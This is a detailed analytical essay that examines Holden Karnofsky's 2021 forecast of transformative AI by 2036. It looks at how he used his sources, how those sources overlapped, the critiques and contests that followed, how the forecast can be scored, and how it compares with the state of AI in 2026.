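Simon and Vasco examined Karnofsky's post for Training for Good's Red Team Challenge, in which participants looked for weaknesses in a plan or an argument. They tested whether he had read his sources accurately and whether his forecast followed from them. They considered only three of the nine pieces linked in the table, because only the survey, Cotra's draft and Davidson's report on past effort seemed to give probabilities of transformative AI by particular years.

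Their readings were close to Karnofsky's:

| Source and figure | Karnofsky's reading | Simon and Vasco's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, chance by 2036 | about 20% | 25% |
| Survey, chance by 2060 | about 50% | 49% |
| Survey, chance by 2100 | about 70% | 69% |
| Cotra, chance by 2036 | more than 10% | 18% |
| Cotra, median date | about 2055 | 2050 |
| Cotra, chance by 2100 | about 80% | 80% |
| Davidson, chance by 2036 | 8% | 8% |
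| Davidson, chance by 2060 | 13% | – |
| Davidson, chance by 2100 | 20% | 18% |

They concluded that he had interpreted the reports accurately. A commenter attributed the different median dates for Cotra's model to rounding, since her spreadsheet gave 2053.

Simon and Vasco then fitted two standard types of curve, lognormal and loguniform, to each source's probabilities for 2036 and 2100. A lognormal curve has a single peak and a long tail of late dates, while a loguniform curve spreads probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between a first and a last date. They also combined the three sources in several ways.

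| Curve | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 25% | 41–42% | 69% |
| Cotra | 18% | 40–41% | 80% |
| Davidson | 8% | 11–12% | 18% |
| Weighted average of the three | 19% | 39–40% | 74% |
| Lognormal curves combined as separate measurements of one date | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| Loguniform curves restricted to the dates they share | 18% | 41% | 80% |

The weighted average gives 65% of the weight to Cotra, 30% to the survey and 5% to Davidson. Simon and Vasco calculated these weights from the spread of the fitted lognormal curves, giving more weight to narrower ones. The weights are not estimates of the ones Karnofsky used, and they don't reflect any judgement about the quality of the sources. Davidson's estimates got very little weight because they are so uncertain. They put about 80% probability on AGI arriving after 2100 or never, which only an extremely wide lognormal curve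 can fit. The 5% happens to match the weight implied by Karnofsky's figure for 2060, but this is weak evidence that he used anything like it.

How the curves were combined mattered more than how they were weighted. With the same relative weights, averaging the three lognormal curves gave a 19% chance by 2036, while treating them as separate measurements of the same date gave 8%. The second method produces a narrower curve, as in Roodman's criticism of how Cotra combined her anchors, and here the narrowing brings the estimate below the 10% floor.

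Simon and Vasco concluded that Karnofsky's forecast was consistent with the sources and seemed reasonable. They described their calculation as mainly a sense check. Their curves gave 8% to 25% for 2036, which they considered consistent with "more than 10%". But three of the ten curves gave 8%, so the calculation supports Karnofsky's figure without ruling out a lower one.

For 2060, every curve gave less than his 50%. They thought this was partly because they had fitted them only to 2036 and 2100, which made the curves less accurate for the years in between. The survey itself gave 49% for 2060, and Cotra's draft gave more than 50%.

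Their main recommendation was that Karnofsky explain how he derived the forecast, for example by stating the weight of each source in numbers or words. They also wanted him to describe the influence of any sources outside the table, and to define transformative AI more clearly so that people could check the predictions against events.

Six of the nine linked pieces came from Open Philanthropy. Simon and Vasco suggested also considering other surveys and forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, and checking whether language barriers had hidden relevant research from China. They still thought the selection balanced breadth and brevity well, but they had not investigated whether the extra sources would change the conclusions.

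They also considered whether publishing the forecast could do harm, since predicting that powerful AI is near might encourage developers to race and neglect safety. They thought Karnofsky's forecast was more likely to make readers expect powerful AI later. His median date was 2060, while the Metaculus community's median for AGI was 2055 when he published and 2040 by the end of May 2022.

### How independent the inputs were

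The agreement among the three estimates is less convincing than it would be if Cotra and Davidson had worked from separate evidence. Both used Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. Davidson also took several figures from Cotra's draft, including past and future computing prices, the high forecast of spending on training and the total computation performed during evolution. These figures affect only the version of Davidson's model that counts computation, but that version accounts for more than half of the 8%.

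Both inputs depend on the same forecast of computing prices, which Davidson took from Cotra and which has computing becoming 100 times cheaper by 2036. If it becomes only about 10 times cheaper, the simplified version of Cotra's model gives about 11% for 2036 instead of 17%. Davidson's estimate from the evolution comparison, assuming a $100 million training run, falls from 13% to about 9%. An error in the forecast would shift both inputs in the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

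Cotra and Davidson both used OpenAI's study of image recognition algorithms, but it can push their estimates in opposite directions. In Cotra's model, faster improvement in algorithms makes transformative AI affordable sooner. In Davidson's conversion from researcher-years to computation, faster improvement makes each increase in computation matter less relative to research. If one doubling of research is worth ten doublings of computation instead of five, Davidson's probability for 2036 in that calculation falls from 7% to 4.4%, assuming a $100 million training run.

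The overlap hardly changes a plain average. Leaving out the computation version lowers Davidson's estimate to just under 5%, and the average of the three inputs falls from 15% to 14%. The overlap matters more if you start from Davidson's estimate and then update on Cotra's, because the forecasts of computing would count twice. Starting from just under 5% avoids this, but the odds must then slightly more than double to reach 10%, instead of rising 1.3 times.

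The same overlap weakens the calculation that produced 8% from the combined lognormal curves. That calculation treats the inputs as separate measurements, which makes sense only if their errors are independent. If the errors are related, the combined curve should be wider, leaving more probability for early dates. The overlap is a reason to trust the inputs' agreement less, but it also weakens one argument for an estimate below the 10% floor.

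The authors were also colleagues who commented on each other's drafts. This could have caught mistakes, but it could also have led them to similar ideas about which assumptions and results were reasonable. The survey respondents were outside this group, but Karnofsky presented his main takeaways from the survey as Cotra's as well as his own, so her report also influenced how he used the outside evidence.

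Because Karnofsky relied heavily on Cotra's model, its errors also affected his estimate. By 2026, Alexander no longer considered the model's median date in the 2050s plausible, as he wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The model was probably the input that weighed most in Karnofsky's estimate, and its median date now looks too late, so this error gives no reason to lower his minimum of ten percent.

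### Which reports had outside review

Karnofsky listed the outside reviews in a footnote, and Simon and Vasco looked up who the reviewers were.

| Report | Outside review |
|---|---|
| Cotra on biological anchors | Seven reviewers, mostly machine learning researchers |
| Davidson on past effort | Four reviewers from philosophy, economics and computer science |
| Davidson on explosive growth | Eight reviewers, mostly economists |
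| Carlsmith on the brain's computing power | No published reviews, but notes from more than 20 conversations with experts |
| Roodman on long-run economic growth | None, though Davidson's growth report covers much of the same analysis |
| Muehlhauser on past AI forecasts | None |

Carlsmith's report came out before Open Philanthropy set up a process for publishing reviews. Simon and Vasco found notes from 23 conversations with experts in fields including neuroscience, physics and neurosurgery. Such conversations can improve a report, but they don't show what an expert thinks of the finished argument. This gap matters more than the missing reviews of Roodman's and Muehlhauser's work, because both Cotra's model and part of Davidson's depend on Carlsmith's number.

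Simon and Vasco judged the reviewers credible from their positions and did not analyse the reviews. Several of Cotra's reviewers were already close to AI safety. Shah worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, Hobbhahn had received funding for independent safety research, and Sam Bowman was a visiting researcher at Anthropic. They were well qualified to find technical errors, but a sceptic worried about a small and insular group might have preferred more reviewers from outside it.

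The reviewers assessed individual reports. Karnofsky listed no review of how he got from the reports to his three probabilities, and a reviewer could not have checked his method because he hadn't stated one. The red-team exercise came closest to such a review, and it led to one small correction. An earlier version of the exercise recommended noting that Muehlhauser's report had not been reviewed, and Karnofsky added this.

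### Different milestones in one total

Any total for 2036 also combines probabilities for three different milestones. The survey's 20% is for high-level machine intelligence, Davidson's 8% is for AGI, and Cotra's 18% is for AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Simon and Vasco mostly agreed with Karnofsky that the mismatch should, if anything, make the total too low for PASTA. They thought machines meeting the survey's or Davidson's definition could also do scientific work, and that the growth in Cotra's definition would be fast enough to produce a very different world. But they noted that PASTA could conceivably be more demanding than some definitions of AGI. Because PASTA might also arrive much earlier than the other milestones, they asked Karnofsky to justify his view that the mismatch was not a major issue.

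Correcting the survey's and Davidson's figures upward by a quarter, to 25% and 10%, would raise the plain average only from 15% to 18%. For the average to reach 25% with Cotra's figure unchanged, the other two would have to be about twice their original values.

The survey's more direct figure for AI research is a median chance of 1% within 20 years. Using this instead of 20% lowers the plain average to 9%, just below the 10% floor. Part of the drop comes from replacing an average with a median, which is usually lower in this survey. The rest comes from respondents' inconsistent answers, which no choice of weights can correct.

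## How outside readers received the estimate

### Readers who used it

In January 2023, Epoch AI published a review of ten forecasts of transformative AI or AGI, including Karnofsky's. Five came from formal models and five from people's judgement. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast. The weights below are the averages of their ratings and add up to 100% within each group.

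| Forecast | Group | Weight | Chance by 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Models | 50% | 8% | 2052 |
| Davidson's estimate from past effort | Models | 28% | 6% | after 2100 |
| Three other models | Models | 22% | 1% to 4% | 2064 or later |
| Samotsvety | Judgement | 40% | 28% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | Judgement | 23% | 29% | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast of 2022 | Judgement | 17% | 15% | 2040 |
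| Karnofsky | Judgement | 12% | 24% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2022 | Judgement | 8% | 12% | 2059 |

Epoch AI's staff gave the two Open Philanthropy models 78% of the weight in their group, which included three other models. These weights are relative, so they don't show that the staff considered the models reliable, and the review doesn't endorse the models' conclusions. The staff also disagreed with each other, with one person giving Cotra's model 14% of the weight and another giving it 83%.

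Of the forecasts based on judgement, the staff most trusted the one from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests. Eight of its members had estimated when a determined questioner would be unable to tell an AI system from a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. The team had recently moved its dates much earlier, largely because it was relying more on models of AI development and less on broad historical comparisons.

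Epoch AI calculated the 24% for 2030 in Karnofsky's row by fitting a gamma curve to his probabilities for 2060 and 2100, leaving out his "more than 10%" for 2036. The curve reaches 10% in 2024 and, in a reconstruction from its published points, about 32% in 2036. Epoch AI warned that the curve would miss important parts of what he believed. His three figures allow a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2024, because a minimum for 2036 doesn't limit the probability for earlier years, but few readers of his posts would conclude that he saw such a chance.

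With all the weights applied, the models give 8% by 2030 and 27% by 2050, and the judgement forecasts give 25% and 57%. Linear interpolation gives a chance by 2036 of about 14% for the models and 35% for the judgement forecasts. Both are above Karnofsky's 10% minimum, although the forecasts concern several different milestones.

Karnofsky's argument also reached people who don't follow forecasting. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, recorded a podcast with him that covered every part of the series. A year after the series began, 80,000 Hours released *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), its longest and most detailed guide to any problem, written mainly for readers new to effective altruism. Karnofsky also discussed his work for a general audience in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*. This coverage shows interest in the argument but is little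 evidence that anyone had checked the estimate.

### Readers who thought it too high or too thinly supported

On the Effective Altruism Forum, some critics of the "most important century" series objected to how loosely Karnofsky argued. One complained that his central claims were vague and seemed to shift, and that his style was too informal and sensational for such a large conclusion. A defender replied that he was writing accessible blog posts, not philosophy papers. That is a fair defence of the style, but it doesn't supply the missing step from the reports to the three probabilities, which Simon and Vasco had also asked him to explain.

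Another critic calculated that readers of the series would have to multiply their odds by 2.5 million to move from a one in ten million chance that ours is the most important century of all to a chance of about one in five. The critic thought an author who wants such a large change should set out the argument precisely, instead of leaving opponents to reconstruct its strongest version. The estimate for 2036 requires a much smaller change, at least for anyone who starts near Davidson's 8%.

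Karnofsky had written that his hypothesis survived the outside reviews, but a critic thought several reviewers had been so negative that anyone who agreed with them would not base decisions on the reports. Either side could cite Halpern, who found Davidson's 8% reasonable but wouldn't have bet on it.

Open Philanthropy then sought criticism by offering $225,000 for essays that changed or clarified the thinking of a panel of its staff (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One of the contest's two questions was how likely AGI was by January 1, 2043. Schukraft and Favaloro defined AGI as roughly AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less.

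The panel's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The chance by 2036 can't be higher than that, so the lowest estimate implies at most about 10% by 2036. AGI is a harder milestone than transformative AI, so that panelist may still have accepted Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10%. But not everyone at the organisation that had commissioned the research found his figure obviously cautious.

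The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the choice of judges. He wrote that a foundation would ordinarily put one or two of its own people on such a panel and fill the rest with leading outside specialists, and that a group with strong and unusual views was likely to reward arguments it was already inclined to accept. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink but replied that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges and decided against them. It wanted to change its own staff's thinking, he said, and an outsider would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view.

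Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) wrote that the entries, taken together, had not changed the judges' views very much. Ted Sanders, an entrant, pointed out under the announcement that only one of the six winning essays was mainly about when AGI would arrive.

In one essay, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow used financial markets to judge whether AGI was close. People who expect AI to make them far richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. If investors expected either outcome soon, interest rates should be high, and they weren't. So either AGI was not close or many people with money at stake were wrong.

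Zvi Mowshowitz and others thought interest rates didn't reflect the possibility of transformative AI, and Daniel Eth thought it was already obvious that investors weren't expecting it. Matthew Barnett doubted that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates, since excitement about AI might lead people to invest more, which would push rates down. Sanders defended the general approach by calculating that if an AI company had a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years, that chance would be worth about $10 trillion, far more than anyone was then investing.

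The market argument is strongest against confident forecasts that transformative AI will arrive early. A 10% chance of it arriving by 2036 would affect interest rates much less than near certainty would, and the effect would be harder to detect among everything else that moves them.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a much more direct challenge in their contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which put the chance at 0.4%. They stressed that the contest's definition was demanding, since it excluded superhuman AI that cost too much to use as well as cheap AI with uneven abilities.

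"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that must all happen by that year and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Researchers must find the necessary algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn tasks faster than people do (40%). The cost of running AI that does the work of one person must fall below $25 an hour (16%). The chance of all three is 3.8%. The other seven, which include making cheap, capable robots, greatly expanding chip production and avoiding disruption by war, reduce it to 0.4%.

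The total is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the individual steps. A total of 0.4% corresponds to an average of about 58% for each of the ten steps, while an average of 79% would give about 10%.

Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on the biological anchors approach, wrote the longest reply, in a comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. He thought the paper treated too many things as separate requirements when strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. If algorithms turn out much better than expected, for example, chips don't need to become as cheap. Christiano illustrated the objection with five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. Their total has a 50% chance of being above average, but requiring all five numbers to be above average lowers the chance to 1 in 32.

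War raises a similar problem. Christiano didn't understand what the paper's 70% for avoiding war measured, since a war would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. He thought war was a reason to expect delay, and that a fair list would also include reasons to expect AGI sooner.

He was most sceptical of the paper's estimate of the computing power needed to run a model. As he read it, the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, which is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. If so, he argued, GPT-3 should have behaved like a brain with about a thousand neurons, and simple robot controllers should have been less capable than worms.

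A reply defending the paper rejected several of these readings, including the one about GPT-3. It also pointed out that the probabilities were conditional, so they already allowed for progress on one step to help with the next. It attributed the low overall probability to honest uncertainty about many steps, and argued that Christiano was the one making confident claims, about algorithms and how quickly AI would improve itself.

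Both sides agreed that their main disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself. If AI can take over research and development, it can help solve the remaining problems, including robots and chips. Christiano expected AI to take over this work well before it could do nearly every valuable task. Karnofsky's milestone, PASTA, is defined by this ability, so a reader can accept 0.4% for the contest's milestone and still give Karnofsky's a much higher probability. The paper is a better argument against expecting cheap AI workers in every job by 2043 than against expecting transformative AI by 2036.

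### The challenge Open Philanthropy rated highest

Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the organisation's views on AI. The tournament's superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did.

In 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, according to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025, which was about right. Spending on training strongly affects how soon powerful AI becomes possible, so an error this large is a good reason to trust the superforecasters' later dates less. It doesn't show that Karnofsky's number was right, but the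 critics Open Philanthropy took most seriously were further off on training costs than its own researcher.

### Readers who thought it too low

The opposite criticism is that ten percent made the danger sound remote. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had expected AGI to be at least 30 years away and had put the chance of AI ruining humanity below 10%. He thought they had reached these beliefs through bad reasoning, used them to decide who got money, and promoted them at the expense of saner views. His main example of bad reasoning about dates was Cotra's model, which he had attacked in 2021. Before making the charge more widely, he asked readers to show him where he was wrong.

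He anticipated the defence that Karnofsky had allowed for an early date, and thought it made things worse. He asked readers to imagine that their ship has hit an iceberg and they are shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. A few passengers start to pay attention. Then somebody in a very expensive suit announces that, according to expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

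The comparison works only if passengers would have gone to the lifeboats without the speech. If nobody was listening to the first alarm, a respectable person mentioning a 10% chance may have made some of them start to worry. Much of the later discussion was about which of these had happened.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety funding at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, even if they didn't consider them the most likely. Shlegeris cited Karnofsky's 2016 remark that the 10% probability had made the cause a higher priority. He thought the grants would have been very different if Open Philanthropy had chosen them for a world without AGI for 30 years.

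Another commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs in about 2020. But they doubted that those beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to prepare for the scenarios they can influence most. The commenter also remembered asking an Open Philanthropy employee for an opinion and getting no answer, because the organisation didn't want grantees to adapt their views to its own.

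Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the estimate. He expected a funder to get papers that did more harm than good if it told researchers that AI was probably far away and probably wouldn't kill everyone, but that it would pay for some papers just in case. He thought some researchers would be selected for agreeing, and others would know what the funder wanted to hear.

Neither side counted the grants. Shlegeris acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of his claims. The best evidence in the exchange is the 2016 post, which shows that Open Philanthropy did more about AI because of the 10% estimate, but not whether a higher estimate would have led it to do something better.

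The same former grantee thought Open Philanthropy's record from 2016 to 2020 looked very good in hindsight. In the grantee's view, nearly everyone else at the time believed, or behaved as if they believed, that AGI was a long way off. The grantee thought Open Philanthropy had only weak arguments to go on, because no strong ones existed, but still decided there was a real chance of AGI within two decades and put a lot of effort into preparing for it. Another reader called the 2016 post's discussion of deep learning prescient.

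Yudkowsky answered that the comparison had to be with a world without Open Philanthropy, and he wasn't sure that fewer people would have listened to his side there. He thought that only ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had changed many minds, and that the organisation's influence was clearly harmful from then on. Shlegeris thought the ship analogy failed here because the person in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

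Some replies suggest that the published figures were more cautious than private opinion. Toby Ord reported that in 2017, eight staff members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their own probability curves for AGI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so six of the eight gave at least a 50% chance by 2036. William MacAskill recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff often expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around the organisation generally expected it earlier than the dates in Cotra's report.

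Ord offered these numbers to show that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford, and they do. But they also support Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity. "More than 10%" was consistent with a private estimate of 50%, but a reader would not have guessed 50% from it. An anonymous commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy wanted to take early dates seriously but keep quiet about it. They feared that openness would attract others to AI without convincing them of the risk. If that recollection is accurate, at least some of the caution was deliberate.

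There is less evidence that Open Philanthropy suppressed early dates in its research. Davidson's later report on how fast AI might take off, published two months after ChatGPT, gave much earlier dates than Cotra's. A contributor to the report recalled that the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the text was essentially finished before ChatGPT appeared. Even so, Cotra's dates were public for more than two years before Davidson's.

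Karnofsky replied in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He now put the chance of transformative AI above 50% by 2036, and even by 2031 or so. He accepted that his old estimate might count as a bad one, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he knew of very few people who had made equally specific forecasts that now looked better, and he named Daniel Kokotajlo as someone who had been more correct.

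He also separated good predictions from good decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy a share, and how to limit the losses if that turns out to be a mistake, without working out a full probability distribution for its price. Karnofsky had thought that 10% to 50% by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. From 2016 to 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left.

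He believed that following the people who predicted the earliest dates would often have led to worse choices. As he remembered it, many of them wanted more money for technical alignment research and less work on policy, and some wanted the organisation to fund anything that could plausibly absorb money. This is a good reply to the claim that a low number must have produced bad grants, but it doesn't address the harm Yudkowsky thought the number did to other people, who heard "10%" without hearing about the plans for three years.

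Yudkowsky fared better in the discussion of the contest. He complained that when Open Philanthropy paid people to change its mind, it rewarded arguments for later dates and lower risk, and that events then pointed the other way. Schukraft had similarly written in 2023 that the winners were more sceptical of the risks than the judges were, which he found unsurprising because the judges wanted challenges to their views. But arguments for earlier dates could also have challenged those views. Hobbhahn made such an argument, which one reader listed among the overlooked entries, and it won nothing.

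Others questioned the accuracy of Yudkowsky's own forecasts. In 2017 he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, and in December 2022 he suggested that children conceived then had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. One commenter took these remarks, which were partly jokes, to imply a median forecast of 2028 to 2030. On that reading, Yudkowsky's forecast will look better than Cotra's only if sufficiently powerful AI arrives before about 2037. Yudkowsky replied that "I don't know" is a better answer than a detailed wrong one.

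### How a minimum can be scored

A scoring rule lets readers compare such forecasts once the result is known. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Probability given for 2036 | Score if transformative AI arrives by then | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
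| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 will score much better than someone who gave it 10% if it arrives by then, and worse if it doesn't. Neither result would prove either of them wrong, because a person who says 10% expects such events to happen one time in ten.

Whether transformative AI arrives by 2036 would still be evidence about which forecaster to trust. Its arrival is five times as likely if the right figure was 50% as if it was 10%, so if it arrives, someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should be about 83% confident in the one who said 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence is weaker, and the same person should be about 64% confident in the one who said 10%.

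Karnofsky's "more than 10%" can't be scored without choosing a specific probability. His own range of 10% to 50% would give a Brier score between 0.81 and 0.25 if transformative AI arrives by 2036. The 10% minimum was mistaken only if the evidence available in 2021 supported a lower probability. The outcome alone can't settle that, because transformative AI could arrive by 2036 even if its probability was 5%, or fail to arrive even if its probability was 50%.

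Karnofsky's estimate is hard to refute because it gives only a minimum probability, but for the same reason it earns him little credit. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, he will have been right not to dismiss the possibility, but so will everyone who put the probability at 15%, 40% or 90%.

Forecasts of smaller steps can help test the reasoning behind the 10%, because they can be checked sooner and there are more of them. Together, their results provide more evidence about that reasoning than the state of the world in 2036 will. Christiano had given an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given 16%. AI did reach it, so Yudkowsky had the better Brier score, 0.71 against 0.85 (lower is better). The result was twice as likely on his figure as on Christiano's, which is some evidence for his view of the pace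 of progress, but not much. Cotra's forecast of training budgets succeeded, and her forecast of algorithmic progress failed.

### AI in December 2026 and the 2021 definitions

AI systems now often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They have also solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing part of the research there.

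PASTA requires more than this. People still do much of the work that advances science and technology, including most physical laboratory work. Mathematics and programming also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can often check the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* describes current systems as "spiky", meaning far better than an expert in some respects and far worse in others. Such a system can make great discoveries while people still do the parts of research that it does badly.

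Still, AI has advanced most impressively in research, which is all PASTA has to do. PASTA now looks much closer than machines that do every job.

AI hasn't met the detailed definition of transformative AI. It can't do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 without help and at a cost similar to employing people. It also hasn't independently developed another technology that transforms the world. It is harder to judge whether AI is already driving a change as large as the industrial revolution, since people in 1810 could not have foreseen most of what that revolution would bring.

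Under the economic version of the definition in Cotra's draft, transformative AI had to be able to raise the growth of the world economy to 20% to 30% a year, from the 2% to 3% she gave for the time of writing. Barnett quoted this passage in a reply to Yudkowsky in December 2025. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for this milestone, and his own was about 2045. He therefore did not think events had refuted Cotra's dates, however well AI performed on tests.

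Other recent forecasts use different milestones:

- Karnofsky's forecast of more than 50% by 2036, and perhaps by 2031, is for transformative AI in the sense of his 2021 posts.
- Cotra, in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, saw a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers. She expects AI to do this by automating all intellectual work.
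- In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gave no probability, but considered it possible that machines would outperform people at many tasks, if not all, within a decade.

The expert panels of 2026 gave later dates for AGI than Karnofsky now gives for transformative AI. He has disclosed that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI, and he accepts that this conflict of interest may affect his views.

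His new forecast is much higher than the 2021 minimum. If that minimum was also his best guess, it implied a chance of about 0.7% a year. The new forecast, a 50% chance by the end of 2031, implies about 11% a year, counted from the end of 2025. Barnett, looking at many of the same AI systems, did not expect transformative AI until about 2045. Part of that gap is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and part comes from different definitions of how much the economy must change before AI counts as transformative.
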